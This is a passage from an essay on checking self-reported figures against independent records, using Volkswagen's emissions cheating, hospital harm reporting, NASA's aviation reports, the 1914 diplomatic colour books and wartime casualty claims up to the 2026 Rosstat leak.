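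A pass on this test was therefore very weak evidence about ordinary driving. Suppose that clean cars always pass, and that dirty cars pass only if they have such software. If one dirty car in ten has it, a pass is ten times as probable for a clean car as for a dirty one. If every dirty car has it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that a car is clean. Repeating the test doesn't help, even in a laboratory the company can't influence, because the software works there too. California ran its own tests, but they had the same fault that made Volkswagen's results misleading. The road tests didn't, because the software couldn't classify a drive up a mountain as a laboratory test.

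A car can also do well on a known test without illegal software if its makers design it mainly for the test conditions. A study of global diesel pollution, summarised by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, found that laboratory-certified diesel cars and vans emitted an average of 2.3 times the legal limit in real use, and heavier vehicles 1.45 times. These figures don't separate cheating from ordinary design choices, but such a wide gap suggests that the laboratory test was a poor guide to the real-world emissions of many vehicles besides Volkswagen's.

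Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests was in about 590,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company admitted to it in stages. In early November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using similar software in its larger diesel engines from 2014 onwards, and later that month company officials told the agency that it had been in all of those models since 2009. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements. One of the charges was obstruction of justice, because Volkswagen had destroyed documents related to the scheme, according to the Justice Department. Internal files alone would therefore have given investigators an incomplete record. The EPA has since added screening for such software to its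 checks.

### What exposed cases leave out

The tobacco, ExxonMobil and Volkswagen cases are famous because somebody exposed them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often company reports mislead. For example, five known scandals in an industry would imply about ten misleading reports if outsiders expose half of them, but about 500 if outsiders expose one in a hundred. Nobody knows the rate of exposure because the unexposed cases are missing from the count.

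The exposed cases are probably also worse than the hidden ones. Testing three cars was enough to reveal emissions at 15 times the limit, but a car that exceeded the limit by a fifth could easily have escaped notice. States sued tobacco companies because they already suspected them of deception, so the files that became public belonged to likely offenders.

Luck also plays a part in what outside measurement finds. Engineers at West Virginia University (2019) recall in a set of slides that the diesel project received about $69,000 and that "serendipity played a major role" in it. The ICCT had asked for cars with particular kinds of pollution control, not for Volkswagens. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about five years, and it might have continued for longer if the project had tested three different cars.

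The scandals prove that such deception can last for years, and they show how it worked. But to estimate how often reports mislead, researchers have to choose cases before anyone knows which are bad, as they have done with hospitals.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

American hospitals ask staff to file an incident report when care harms a patient, and administrators rely on these reports to find safety problems. The best test of how complete the reports are is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog within the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

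The inspectors took a random sample of 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then reviewed the suspicious cases. They identified 302 harmful events, from infections to fatal bleeding. The inspectors described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether any incident report covered it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports for 40 of them, or 14%.

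Because the patients were a random sample, this figure applies to Medicare patients nationally, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Staff were no more likely to report serious harm, and had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true share may be a little higher than 14%, since hospitals had to search for reports about two years old and may have missed or withheld some.

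The inspectors also asked administrators why staff had not reported the other 253 events.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| No visible error had caused the harm | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| There was little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| Such events happen often in hospitals | 8% |
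| Symptoms appeared after the patient had left | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| Staff would not have seen it as reportable, no reason given | 2% |
| Staff usually report such events but did not this time | 25% |

Most of these explanations involve no intention to hide anything. Staff associated reporting with mistakes, and didn't think of a common infection as something to report. They had reported every fall in the sample, since hospitals train them to, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related injuries. Fear of blame doesn't appear in the table, possibly because the inspectors asked administrators, who were guessing at other people's motives and had a reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

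An earlier study, *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011), found even fewer reports. It examined the records of 795 patients at three large hospitals known for their safety programmes. Using a method called the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers looked for clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, then investigated whether something had gone wrong. They found 354 harmful events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found 4, or 1% of the combined total of 393.

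Five of the ten researchers worked for the institute that developed the trigger tool, so they had an interest in its success. They checked it at one hospital against a separate, doctor-led review of the patients' complete files. The tool had identified 95% of the patients who had suffered harm, and the hospital's reporting system had identified none. But the tool's record is also incomplete. In the severity breakdown printed by American Medical News (2011), the tool found four deaths, and the search of discharge codes found another four.

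The two studies support each other less than they appear to, because the inspector general's nurses used a modified version of the same tool. Classen and colleagues chose three hospitals with unusually strong programmes, so their 1% isn't a national estimate. The inspectors defined a report more broadly, so that it could include a log of infections, and they told hospitals exactly which events to look for. Both differences would tend to raise the share of events they counted as reported. Even so, both studies found that the large majority of harmful events never reached the reporting system.

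The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals provided information on 266 harmful events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, while the rest were unclear. The 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the new study also counted events that hospitals had caught by other means. Most of the 94 had come to light through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) attributes many of the misses to narrow definitions of harm.

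Those definitions also make it unsafe to compare hospitals by the number of reports they file. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, from Becker's Hospital Review, notes that one hospital may require staff to report an event that another does not. A few hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death.

Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside authorities. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported 5 of those, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They reported another 7 voluntarily. Fifteen events are too few to estimate precisely how often hospitals comply, but nursing homes also fell well short. A September 2025 study listed on the office's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that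 caused major injury and a hospital stay.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Fear of punishment discourages reporting, so aviation protects people who report. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can describe the mistake to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing the account. If the pilot reports within ten days and the violation was unintentional, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

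This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes they might otherwise keep quiet about. A hospital that copied it might hear more from frightened staff but would still miss infections and side effects that nobody thought to report.

NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody knows what share of incidents pilots report. If incidents fell from 1,000 to 700 a year while the share reported rose from 10% to 20%, the number of reports would rise from 100 to 140 even though flying had become safer. Hospital administrators told the inspector general that their own figures had the same problem, and it also affects counts of AI incidents. The protection for pilots who report adds a bias, because they have most to gain from it when they have broken a rule and think the FAA might find out, and nothing to gain from it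 when they report a mechanical oddity that broke no rule.

The reports still set a minimum. If NASA receives 100 credible reports of a particular hazard in a year, and they describe separate events, the hazard occurred at least 100 times. Investigators can also learn from a detailed account of how a mistake occurred without knowing how common it is. To estimate a rate, they would have to pick flights at random and check each one against a separate record, such as its radar track. The HHS Office of Inspector General used random samples of patients' records in *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, which allowed it to compare rates over time. It found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2008, and about a quarter did in October 2018.

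## Governments' published documents on the outbreak of war in 1914

Historians can check how fairly the main governments described their own diplomacy at the outbreak of the First World War, even though nobody can draw a random sample of a government's secret telegrams. The governments published their own selections of papers within about seven months, and revolution, defeat and rivalry later led to the release of most of the files behind them, which allows a nearly full comparison.

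After an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Austria-Hungary did the same the next day, and Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia on 1 August. France and Britain were in the war by 4 August. Each government told its people that the enemy was to blame, and each published diplomatic papers to prove it, in collections that became known as *colour books* after their covers. The dates in the table come from *Revisionists, anti-revisionists, and the world war of documents*, a survey of these collections.

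| Book | Published | Main gaps and changes |
|---|---|---|
| German White Book | 4 August 1914 | Nearly all correspondence between Berlin and Vienna is missing |
| British White Paper, later part of a Blue Book | 6 August 1914 | Part of a telegram about French and Russian talks is missing |
| Russian Orange Book | 7 August 1914 | No notice of Russia's general mobilisation; cuts in the telegrams to and from Paris |
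| Serbian Blue Book | November 1914 | Hard to check, because Yugoslavia refused to publish the files after the war |
| French Yellow Book | 1 December 1914 | Several telegrams have false wording |
| Austro-Hungarian Red Book | February 1915 | The decision to attack and partition Serbia is missing |

Belgium also issued a Grey Book, which historians still use because there is no fuller Belgian collection.

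### What the editors cut and changed

Diplomats compiled the colour books, and the purpose of some was obvious. The subtitle of the English text of the German Foreign Office's book, *Germany's Reasons for War with Russia* (1914), accuses Russia and its ruler of betraying Germany's confidence and so causing the war. The book contained few documents and convinced few readers. According to the American historian Schmitt (1961), in *With How Little Wisdom*, the British government even included it in a volume it distributed around the world as propaganda.

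The British White Paper was much fuller, and more than a million copies circulated. Foreign Office officials prepared it in a great hurry and reworded every coded telegram. They also cut the part of a telegram of 24 July in which the British ambassador in St Petersburg described talks between the French president, Raymond Poincaré, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov. The full text appeared in a 1926 volume of *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914*, the official collection edited by Gooch and Temperley. In the volume's introduction, the Foreign Office's historical adviser, James Headlam-Morley, explains the cut as a courtesy, since Britain did not publish, without their consent, what friendly governments had told it in confidence.

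If the only reason for the cut was to protect allies' confidences, it was not selective publication. But a rule that protects those confidences also removes evidence of what the allies had agreed, so readers in 1914 lost the same information whatever the motive.

The Russian cuts came to light after the Bolsheviks opened the tsar's archives. On behalf of the German Foreign Office, Romberg (1923) printed the actual telegrams between Paris and St Petersburg in *Falsifications of the Russian orange book*. Reviewers drew opposite conclusions. The Nation's *How the Russians Lied* (1922), an American magazine article about the German edition, reports that the Orange Book had printed only 9 of 29 Franco-Russian documents honestly. *The Great Lie*, a newspaper article from January 1923, accuses the editors of removing everything that helped Germany or hurt the Allies. But the British reviewer in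 The Spectator's *The Falsifications of the Russian Orange Book* (1923) thought the additions were trivial and nearly all the missing passages were unimportant or repeated what other books had printed.

The reviewer made a possible exception for a telegram of 31 July, in which the Russian military attaché in Paris reported, on the French war minister's authority, that the French government was "firmly decided on war". The reviewer suspected that translation had sharpened the phrase, and added that there was no hope of peace anyway by late that night, when the telegram was sent. The figure of 9 in 29 shows how often the editors intervened, but it is a poor measure of how far they misled anyone, because one telegram like this could matter more than nineteen harmless cuts.

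The Soviet government also published the Russian foreign ministry's diary for 16 July to 2 August 1914. It appeared in English as *How the war began in 1914* (1925), with an introduction by Baron Schilling and a foreword by Sazonov.

The French Yellow Book contains the best-documented forgery. On 31 July the French ambassador in St Petersburg, Maurice Paléologue, sent Paris a single sentence reporting that Russia had ordered general mobilisation. In the Yellow Book, where it is No. 118, French officials replaced this with two paragraphs of their own, in which Russia was responding to Austria-Hungary's general mobilisation and to six days of secret German preparations. Becker (2012), in *Le mensonge en histoire*, prints both texts and concludes that practically everything in the published one is false. Russia had ordered its mobilisation on the afternoon of 30 July, and Austria-Hungary did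 not follow until 12:23 the next day. Reversing the order made Russia, France's ally, appear to have acted in self-defence.

The officials also rewrote a dispatch about a meeting in November 1913, at which the German emperor, Wilhelm II, had told the king of the Belgians that French aggressiveness was making war inevitable. In the published version, Germany wanted war. Becker adds that the Belgian historian Jean Stengers found that the French ambassador in Berlin had already altered the emperor's words in the original dispatch, though Stengers could not discover why. A researcher who found the original in the archive would therefore still have had an inaccurate account of the meeting.

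Wegerer (1927), in *Das Französische Gelbbuch von 1914*, published a corrected Yellow Book with 26 additional documents and new wording for five of the old ones. Wegerer worked for a Berlin institute that campaigned against the charge of German war guilt, so he was as interested a party as the French officials. But he drew largely on French sources, including a report by the French Senate and a book by Poincaré, who had little reason to invent evidence against the Yellow Book. He also identified a German military memorandum in the Yellow Book as a forgery. He left open whether the French government had forged it or had received a fake from one of its spies, in which case the government may have published it in good faith.

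### What readers worked out during the war

A conversation between an ambassador and a foreign minister leaves a record on each side, so diplomacy produces many facts that both sides know and can prove, as the theory of rival disclosers requires. Agreement between enemies about what was said is good corroboration. *The Diplomatic Correspondence Leading up to the War* (1915), an article in an American law journal, compares the Orange Book and Red Book accounts of a conversation on 26 July between Sazonov and the Austro-Hungarian ambassador. The accounts' dates differ by a day, but they are similar enough that the article treats them as describing the same conversation.

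Allies could also contradict each other by accident. Helfferich (1915), in *The Genesis of the Great War*, searched the British, French and Russian books for inconsistencies on Germany's behalf. He noticed that the British ambassador to Russia, on the same day as Paléologue's supposed telegram, had explained Russia's mobilisation without mentioning a general mobilisation by Austria-Hungary. Another document in the British book indicated that Austria-Hungary's order had come later. The Orange Book gave no reason for Russia's general mobilisation, and readers could learn of it only because Sazonov mentioned Germany's demand that Russia stop.

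Helfferich also looked for slips. A Yellow Book document dated July 1913 describes the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, as hinting that he would take his revenge, but Kiderlen-Wächter had died in December 1912. A French note in the first edition of the British book is dated 30 July and describes German patrols crossing the border "yesterday, Friday", but 29 July was a Wednesday. By the third edition the word "Friday" had disappeared. Helfferich took this as proof of fabrication, but a clerk could have put the wrong date on a genuine note.

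So by 1915 a careful reader could show, without access to any archive, that the main claim in No. 118 was false. Few people on the other side took notice. Schmitt recalled in 1960 that neither he nor anyone else he knew of had thought to doubt the documents' integrity. In France, the scholars Émile Durkheim and Ernest Denis wrote in 1915 that Austria-Hungary had certainly mobilised first. The historian Jules Isaac repeated this in a school textbook and began to correct it only in 1922. That July, René Viviani, the prime minister to whom Paléologue had addressed his telegram, was still telling parliament the same thing. Helfferich's interest justified doubting his conclusions, but not ignoring an argument that anyone could check in the British government's own book.

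Helfferich had examined only the enemy's books, but the largest gap was in Germany's White Book. The law-journal article credits an American lawyer, James Beck, with pointing out that the White Book left out practically all the correspondence between Berlin and Vienna, and adds that the Red Book supplied only a little of it. Nobody outside the two governments could tell what the missing telegrams contained. Germany had admitted approving Austria-Hungary's course in advance but denied having seen the text of the ultimatum. The article accepts the denial because the evidence against it was hearsay.

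The colour books were therefore most useful for checking conversations between opponents and least useful for finding out what allies had said to each other. Germany could not publish Poincaré's talks with Sazonov, and France could not publish Vienna's messages to Berlin. The allies who took part in these exchanges had a reason to keep quiet about them.

### Why revolution and defeat mattered

The people who overthrew the governments of 1914 had good reason to open these files, which those governments had an interest in keeping closed. Two days after the October Revolution began in 1917, Lenin announced that Russia would publish the tsar's secret treaties, one of which promised Italy territory in return for entering the war. A revolutionary government in Bavaria published its files on the outbreak of war, hoping to win the Allies' trust before the peace negotiations. The new republican governments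 in Vienna and Berlin published larger collections in 1919.

According to Schmitt, these collections revealed what the White and Red Books had left out. Austria-Hungary had decided to attack and partition Serbia, even at the risk of war with Russia, and had told Germany, which agreed and urged it to act at once.

The new governments' disclosures were less against their own interest than they look, because they incriminated the previous governments and the new ones hoped for a milder peace. Karl Kautsky, the socialist who compiled the German documents, was already convinced of Germany's guilt, and this influenced his selection, according to the survey of the collections. But before the collection came out, two editors whom the survey describes as more patriotic took over. Both Kautsky and the later editors kept the damaging documents, which is stronger evidence that the documents were genuine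 than Kautsky's promise to be objective.

### The larger German collection

By then Germany's interest had changed. The Treaty of Versailles had held Germany and its allies responsible for the war, and a new coalition had replaced the government that appointed Kautsky. Schmitt says the coalition was appalled by Kautsky's findings but did not dare suppress them, so it tried to dilute them by ordering a collection of documents on the years before the crisis. The collection, *Die Grosse Politik*, came out in 40 volumes between 1922 and 1927.

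The choice of period helped Germany. Kautsky's volumes concentrated on what Berlin did in July 1914, whereas *Die Grosse Politik*, which starts in 1871, drew attention to what every other government had done over more than four decades. Even with 40 volumes, it was a small selection. It has about 15,000 documents for 44 years, or roughly 340 a year. A later Austrian collection has 11,000 on Balkan policy alone for 1908 to 1914, or well over 1,500 a year.

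The chief editor, Friedrich Thimme, was highly regarded, and for years most historians assumed that he had not withheld awkward documents. But when Gottlieb von Jagow, a former German foreign secretary, told Thimme that political aims must come first, Thimme assured him that the editing would prevent any harm. In a 1928 memorandum, Thimme acknowledged leaving out documents for the sake of current German policy. One, from 1905, showed that Germany had opposed taking in Austria if the Habsburg empire broke up. This would have been embarrassing in 1928, when Germany was promoting a union with Austria. Others, from 1911, concerned the French politician Joseph Caillaux, whom Thimme did not want to embarrass in case he returned to power.

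A second change of regime exposed another omission. China's communist government gave the files of the old German legation in Peking to East Germany, where Fritz Klein compared them with the chapter on the Boxer Rebellion of 1900. In 1959 Klein reported that the editors had suppressed documents unfavourable to Germany and summarised an important instruction misleadingly in a footnote.

Historians still use *Die Grosse Politik* because leaving some documents out does not make the others less genuine. Its editors misled readers mainly through omission and framing.

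### Pressure on the governments that had not fallen

Britain and France had no revolution, and their governments were slower to publish. According to Hansard, the MP E. D. Morel asked the British government in July 1924 to correct the Orange Book, which it had reissued to the British public in 1914. The minister refused and pointed to a planned British collection that would include correspondence between Britain and Russia. The disputed telegrams had passed between Russia and France, so that collection would not have corrected them.

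Meanwhile the German volumes were changing historians' minds. *The Origins Of The Second World War* notes that Germany was well ahead with its publications, so most early histories relied on German material or favoured the German side. In 1926 a senior French diplomat, Pierre de Margerie, warned that world opinion was turning against France for this reason. Wegerer wrote that year that if France alone kept its files closed, people would suspect they contained something intolerable. This is the reasoning behind unraveling, and it had some effect. Britain published eleven volumes between 1926 and 1938, and France started its own collection in 1929.

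Publication was slow and incomplete. France finished its volumes on the July crisis only in 1936. Italy, which had stayed neutral in 1914 and faced no accusation of starting the war, published nothing until after the Second World War. The new collections also involved conflicts of interest. Only 19 of the French commission's 54 members were historians, and the rest included Paléologue. The commission nevertheless published many documents that hurt France's case. In Britain, Gooch and Temperley declared that they would resign if anyone insisted on omitting a vital document.

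Rivalry helped bring out the truth, but only after other forces had opened the first archives. Even then, it settled questions of fact better than questions of blame. Historians now know who mobilised first, though not why Paléologue's short telegram took about ten hours to reach Paris. In 1960, when most of the same documents were available to everyone, Schmitt found that German writers still blamed Russia and Austrian writers still blamed Serbia. He found no French or British writer who admitted that their own country was even partly responsible. In the following decade, the German historian Fritz Fischer used new documents to argue that Germany had deliberately risked a European war, and historians still debate how far he was right.

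The colour books show that governments will forge documents as well as withhold them, but not how often. They all came from one crisis, and the governments were answering each other, so the books do not count as six independent cases. The number of known forgeries is also not a fair measure of each government's honesty, because German researchers spent years looking for errors in the French and Russian books while the Serbian files remained closed.

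In 1939 Britain again published papers on the outbreak of a war. Schmitt reports that the complete correspondence, released after the war, showed that nobody had tampered with them. But almost everyone outside Germany already blamed Germany for that war, so British officials had much less to gain from altering the record than in 1914.

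## Wartime loss figures compared with enemy records and rival counts

An army needs to know its own losses to replace soldiers and machines, so its internal loss records are a good check on what the enemy claims to have destroyed, once historians can read them. This comparison is easiest for air combat, where each loss is a single aircraft that didn't return.

### Air combat in 1940 and 1943

During the Battle of Britain, between 10 July and 31 October 1940, the Royal Air Force (RAF) estimated that it had destroyed 2,692 German aircraft. German records show 1,733 lost and 643 damaged, according to the RAF Museum's *Citizen Airman 2*. The British estimate was 55% too high, and it exceeded even the combined German total of lost and damaged aircraft.

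The error was largest on 15 September, when the RAF announced 183 victories and the Germans lost 56 aircraft. British pilots were usually outnumbered, but that day more than 250 of their fighters met a first raid of 25 bombers and 120 escorts, so several pilots often fired at the same aircraft. Nine pilots from five squadrons claimed one Dornier bomber that came down in central London. Intelligence officers allowed all nine claims, and headquarters logged nine victories. Two officers there had until the BBC's nine o'clock news to add up every claim that had arrived by seven.

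Those nine pilots may all have been honest. Intelligence officers questioned each pilot individually, which can expose a boast but can't reveal that several pilots have claimed the same aircraft. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, knew about the problem and wrote in a wartime despatch, later printed in The London Gazette (1946): "I must disclaim any exact accuracy in the estimates of Enemy losses." But he judged the totals "perhaps not far out", because he thought double counting was roughly offset by aircraft that pilots had reported only as damaged or probably destroyed but that never got home. His argument was reasonable and honest, but the error it excused made his own command look more successful.

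Dowding called the German claims ludicrous. He accepted that the Germans might be mistaken about British losses, but said they knew they were lying about their own. He was their opponent, but his distinction is useful. A force can overstate the enemy's losses in good faith, because its pilots may see a smoking aircraft dive into cloud and never learn what happened to it. It is much less likely to make an honest mistake about its own losses, so a large understatement of those is better evidence of propaganda.

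In August 1940 the British air minister worried about how Americans would view the gap between the two sides' figures. Dowding replied that they would soon find out which were right, because if the German figures were correct, the Germans would be in London within a week. Events can expose a wild exaggeration this way, but not a moderate one. Britain won the battle with claims that were 55% too high, and for years nobody outside Germany could have known. The Luftwaffe (the German air force) also overclaimed seriously, and its crews suffered for it when they met hundreds of fighters over London after their commanders had told them that the RAF was down to its last 50.

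Three years later, German claims were much more accurate. Lawrence's *Soviet versus German kill claims at Kursk* compares claims with recorded losses in the southern part of the battle. A German air corps claimed 658 aircraft between 4 and 18 July 1943, and the two Soviet air armies facing it recorded 658 losses. The exact match is partly luck. On 5 July the Germans claimed 260 aircraft, 220 shot down by pilots and 40 by anti-aircraft guns, but the Soviets reported losing 187, so the Germans must have undercounted on other days. Soviet claims in the same battle were more than eight times the German losses.

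A reader can't correct all air combat claims by dividing them by a standard factor. The right factor was about 1.6 for the RAF over four months, 3.3 for the same force on one day, 1 for the Germans at Kursk and over 8 for their opponents. Working out these factors required the other side's records.

### Estimating bias from the claims alone

Enemy records are usually closed while a war is still in progress. Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, tried to estimate each source's bias from the published claims instead. They collected 4,609 claims about deaths, injuries and losses of equipment such as tanks in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They sorted the claims by source, with separate groups for Russian, Ukrainian, British, American and United Nations sources, open-source investigators, and everyone else.

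The statistical model assumes that a reported figure is, on average, the true figure multiplied by a bias factor. Each source has its own factor for each side and each type of loss. A factor of 1 means no bias, and 0.5 means the source reports half the true losses. The model estimates the factors and the true losses together. It also uses figures for one type of loss to fill gaps in another, assuming that an army losing many armoured vehicles is probably losing many soldiers too.

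Radford and colleagues estimated that 76,687 Russian and 17,223 Ukrainian soldiers had died by 23 February 2023. Russian sources reported about 0.3 Russian deaths for every one estimated, and 4.3 Ukrainian deaths for every one estimated. Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice as many Russian deaths as the study estimated, although the uncertainty range for that ratio just reached 1, which would mean no bias. The study found no evidence of systematic bias in Ukrainian sources' reports of Ukraine's own deaths.

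These factors measure how far each source departs from the model's estimate, not from a known true figure. On 21 September 2022 Russia's defence minister announced that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died. The same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510. If these were the only two reports, they would fit at least three explanations equally well. Ukraine could be right, with Russia admitting to about a ninth of its dead. Russia could be right, with Ukraine exaggerating ninefold. Or the true number could be about 18,000, with Russia reporting a third of that number and Ukraine three times that number.

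To choose between them, the model assumes that a source is unbiased unless the data suggest otherwise. In the example with two reports, it settles on the middle answer because that requires the least bias from each side. Radford and colleagues call this assumption conservative, and it is hard to think of a more neutral one. But it works only if the sources' errors tend to cancel out. If most sources are biased in the same direction, the estimate will be too, and the bias can't be detected from the data. Three of the groups were made up of Ukrainian, American and British sources, who were on the same side.

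The large number of claims is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ukrainian sources made 3,858 of the 4,609, or 84%. Almost all the claims were running totals, so an error in Monday's total carries into Tuesday's, but the model gives each total its own random error, as if it were a fresh observation. The bias factor can account for a constant exaggeration, but not for a source that becomes more or less honest as the war goes on.

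### Counting the dead by other means

Three other counts of Russian deaths don't depend on what either army announced. One is a list of named dead kept by journalists at Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, and BBC News Russian. Volunteers help them gather the names from relatives' posts, local news and regional officials' statements. The list had 15,136 names after a year of war, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Journalists confirm death of 15,100 Russian soldiers in one year of war* (2023). This is a minimum, because many families never post anything.

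Meduza's *Bring out your dead* (2023) describes a second method, based on Russia's registry of inheritance cases. Before the invasion, relatives of men aged 20 to 24 opened about 33 cases a week. In the first week of the war they opened 117, while the number for women of the same age hardly rose. Not every dead soldier leaves property, so the researchers looked up men from the named list and found inheritance cases for about 60% of those in that age group. Each extra case therefore stood for about 1.7 deaths. The researchers repeated this for other ages and for groups such as convicts.

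The third count uses official death statistics. Kobak, Bessudnov and colleagues calculated how many more young men died than expected from the earlier trend, using women's deaths to remove the effect of Covid-19 (*War fatalities in Russia in 2022–2023 estimated via excess male mortality*, 2024).

| Count of Russian military deaths | Up to | Deaths | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian defence ministry | 21 September 2022 | 5,937 | |
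| Excess male deaths (Kobak and colleagues) | End of 2022 | 20,600 | 19,200–22,000 |
| Named list | 24 February 2023 | 15,136 | |
| Model of published claims (Radford and colleagues) | 23 February 2023 | 76,687 | 38,670–139,772 |
| Inheritance cases (Meduza) | 27 May 2023 | 47,000 | 40,000–55,000 |

The model's central estimate is far above the inheritance figure for three months later. The inheritance and excess-mortality figures both leave out missing soldiers whom nobody had declared dead, and the inheritance figure also leaves out Ukrainians who fought in Russia's proxy forces. The true number was therefore higher than either figure, but probably nearer the bottom of the model's range than the middle.

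That changes the bias factors. If the 20,600 deaths in 2022 were spread evenly over the months of war, about 14,000 had occurred by 21 September. Russia's announcement covered about 40% of that number, and Ukraine's figure was about four times as high, compared with "nearly double" in the model. Allowing for unregistered deaths would lower both ratios. Outside records therefore support the finding that Russia hid most of its losses, but the model may have understated how much Ukrainian sources exaggerated them.

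### The leaked death registry

A much fuller record appeared in November 2026. Two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, broke into Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, and gave journalists its database of nearly 11.7 million deaths registered since January 2021. Mediazona and Meduza found at least 490,000 Russian military deaths registered by late September 2026 and estimate that the true number could exceed 720,000, allowing for registration delays, according to The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026).

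The same journalists revised their estimate because of the new data. In May, Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) used inheritance cases to estimate deaths up to the end of 2025. The figure for that date is now about 530,000, according to Glavcom's *Кремль спалив ціле покоління росіян* (2026), a Ukrainian opinion column. Part of the increase is because the new estimate includes missing soldiers who are probably dead, while the May estimate covered only deaths that the authorities had confirmed.

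Ukraine's General Staff now puts Russian losses at 1,639,641 killed and injured, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026). Radford and colleagues estimated 2.9 Russian casualties for every death. If that ratio still held, 720,000 deaths would mean about 2.1 million casualties, well above the Ukrainian claim. The ratio may have changed, but discounting today's Ukrainian total as heavily as the exaggeration in 2022 warranted would probably give a figure that is much too low.

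There is no such record to check Ukraine's own losses against. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2026 that at least 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed and that a large number were missing, according to The Straits Times' *Hacked records show 400,000 Russians killed in war on Ukraine* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had just estimated up to 140,000 deaths. The model's finding that Ukrainian sources were unbiased about their own dead is weak evidence about the official figure today, because it rested on first-year data with only 67 claims about Ukrainian military deaths from all sources combined.

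### Press reports compared with military logs

Many war researchers use databases built largely from news reports. Journalists have different interests from armies, but they can't cover every event. Researchers can compare these databases with two sets of American military records, from Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers wrote these logs for internal use, so they had less reason to distort the numbers than a press office would have, although they may have recorded some dead civilians as insurgents.

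In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Nils Weidmann describes matching 1,077 deadly clashes in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009 that appeared in both the military log and the international press. The two sources gave the same number of casualties in about half the cases. Where they differed, the press figure was about as likely to be too low as too high, so he found no support for the fear that reporters inflate deaths to sell a story. Press reports were less accurate about location. Only about half placed the event within 15 kilometres of where the military had recorded it, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas with fewer witnesses.

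That comparison covers only events the press reported. In a second study, *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann started from a military log of almost all insurgent attacks and checked which ones had reached the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported. This bias can mislead research on whether phones help insurgents organise. Press data suggest that phone coverage increases violence, but the effect disappears in the military data.

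Weidmann suggests that researchers who have no military log test whether the apparent effect of phones on violence shrinks as attacks get larger. An attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phones, so if the effect shrinks, selective reporting probably explains it. An earlier finding about phones and violence in Africa showed this pattern.

*Views to a war* (2014) compared the American log of the Iraq war with Iraq Body Count, a project that records civilian deaths. Even in the subsets where the two sources agreed best overall, they differed significantly on the number of deaths each day and the timing of events. Two sources can reach similar totals while recording partly different events, in which case both totals are too low.

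Staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which produces one of the most widely used databases of conflict deaths, think their own figures are generally too low. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed the people who turn news and other reports into data. According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), thirteen coders saw examples of events with a given number of recorded deaths, such as 13, and said how probable they thought various true numbers were. A statistical model then turned their answers into a range for every event in the database. These ranges are wider than the low and high estimates that the programme publishes, and they correct for its tendency to undercount.

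The coders' judgment is useful because they know how thin some of the reports are and had no obvious motive to criticize their own data. But it is still the opinion of thirteen colleagues who share training and sources, and none of them had a fuller record to consult. They could also judge only events that somebody had reported. Places that reporters can't reach are often closed to human rights groups too. In Gibilisco and Steinberg's model, this kind of shared obstacle makes official and watchdog records fail together.

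### What makes a second count worth having

Before the Rosstat leak, several estimates of Russian deaths seemed to support each other, though two of them were not independent. CSIS put deaths at up to 325,000 by December 2025, and Mediazona put them at 352,000 by the same date. According to Hrabchuk (2026), in *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine*, CSIS had drawn on Mediazona's list of names, as well as British government estimates and interviews with officials. If the new estimate of 530,000 is right, both figures were much too low.

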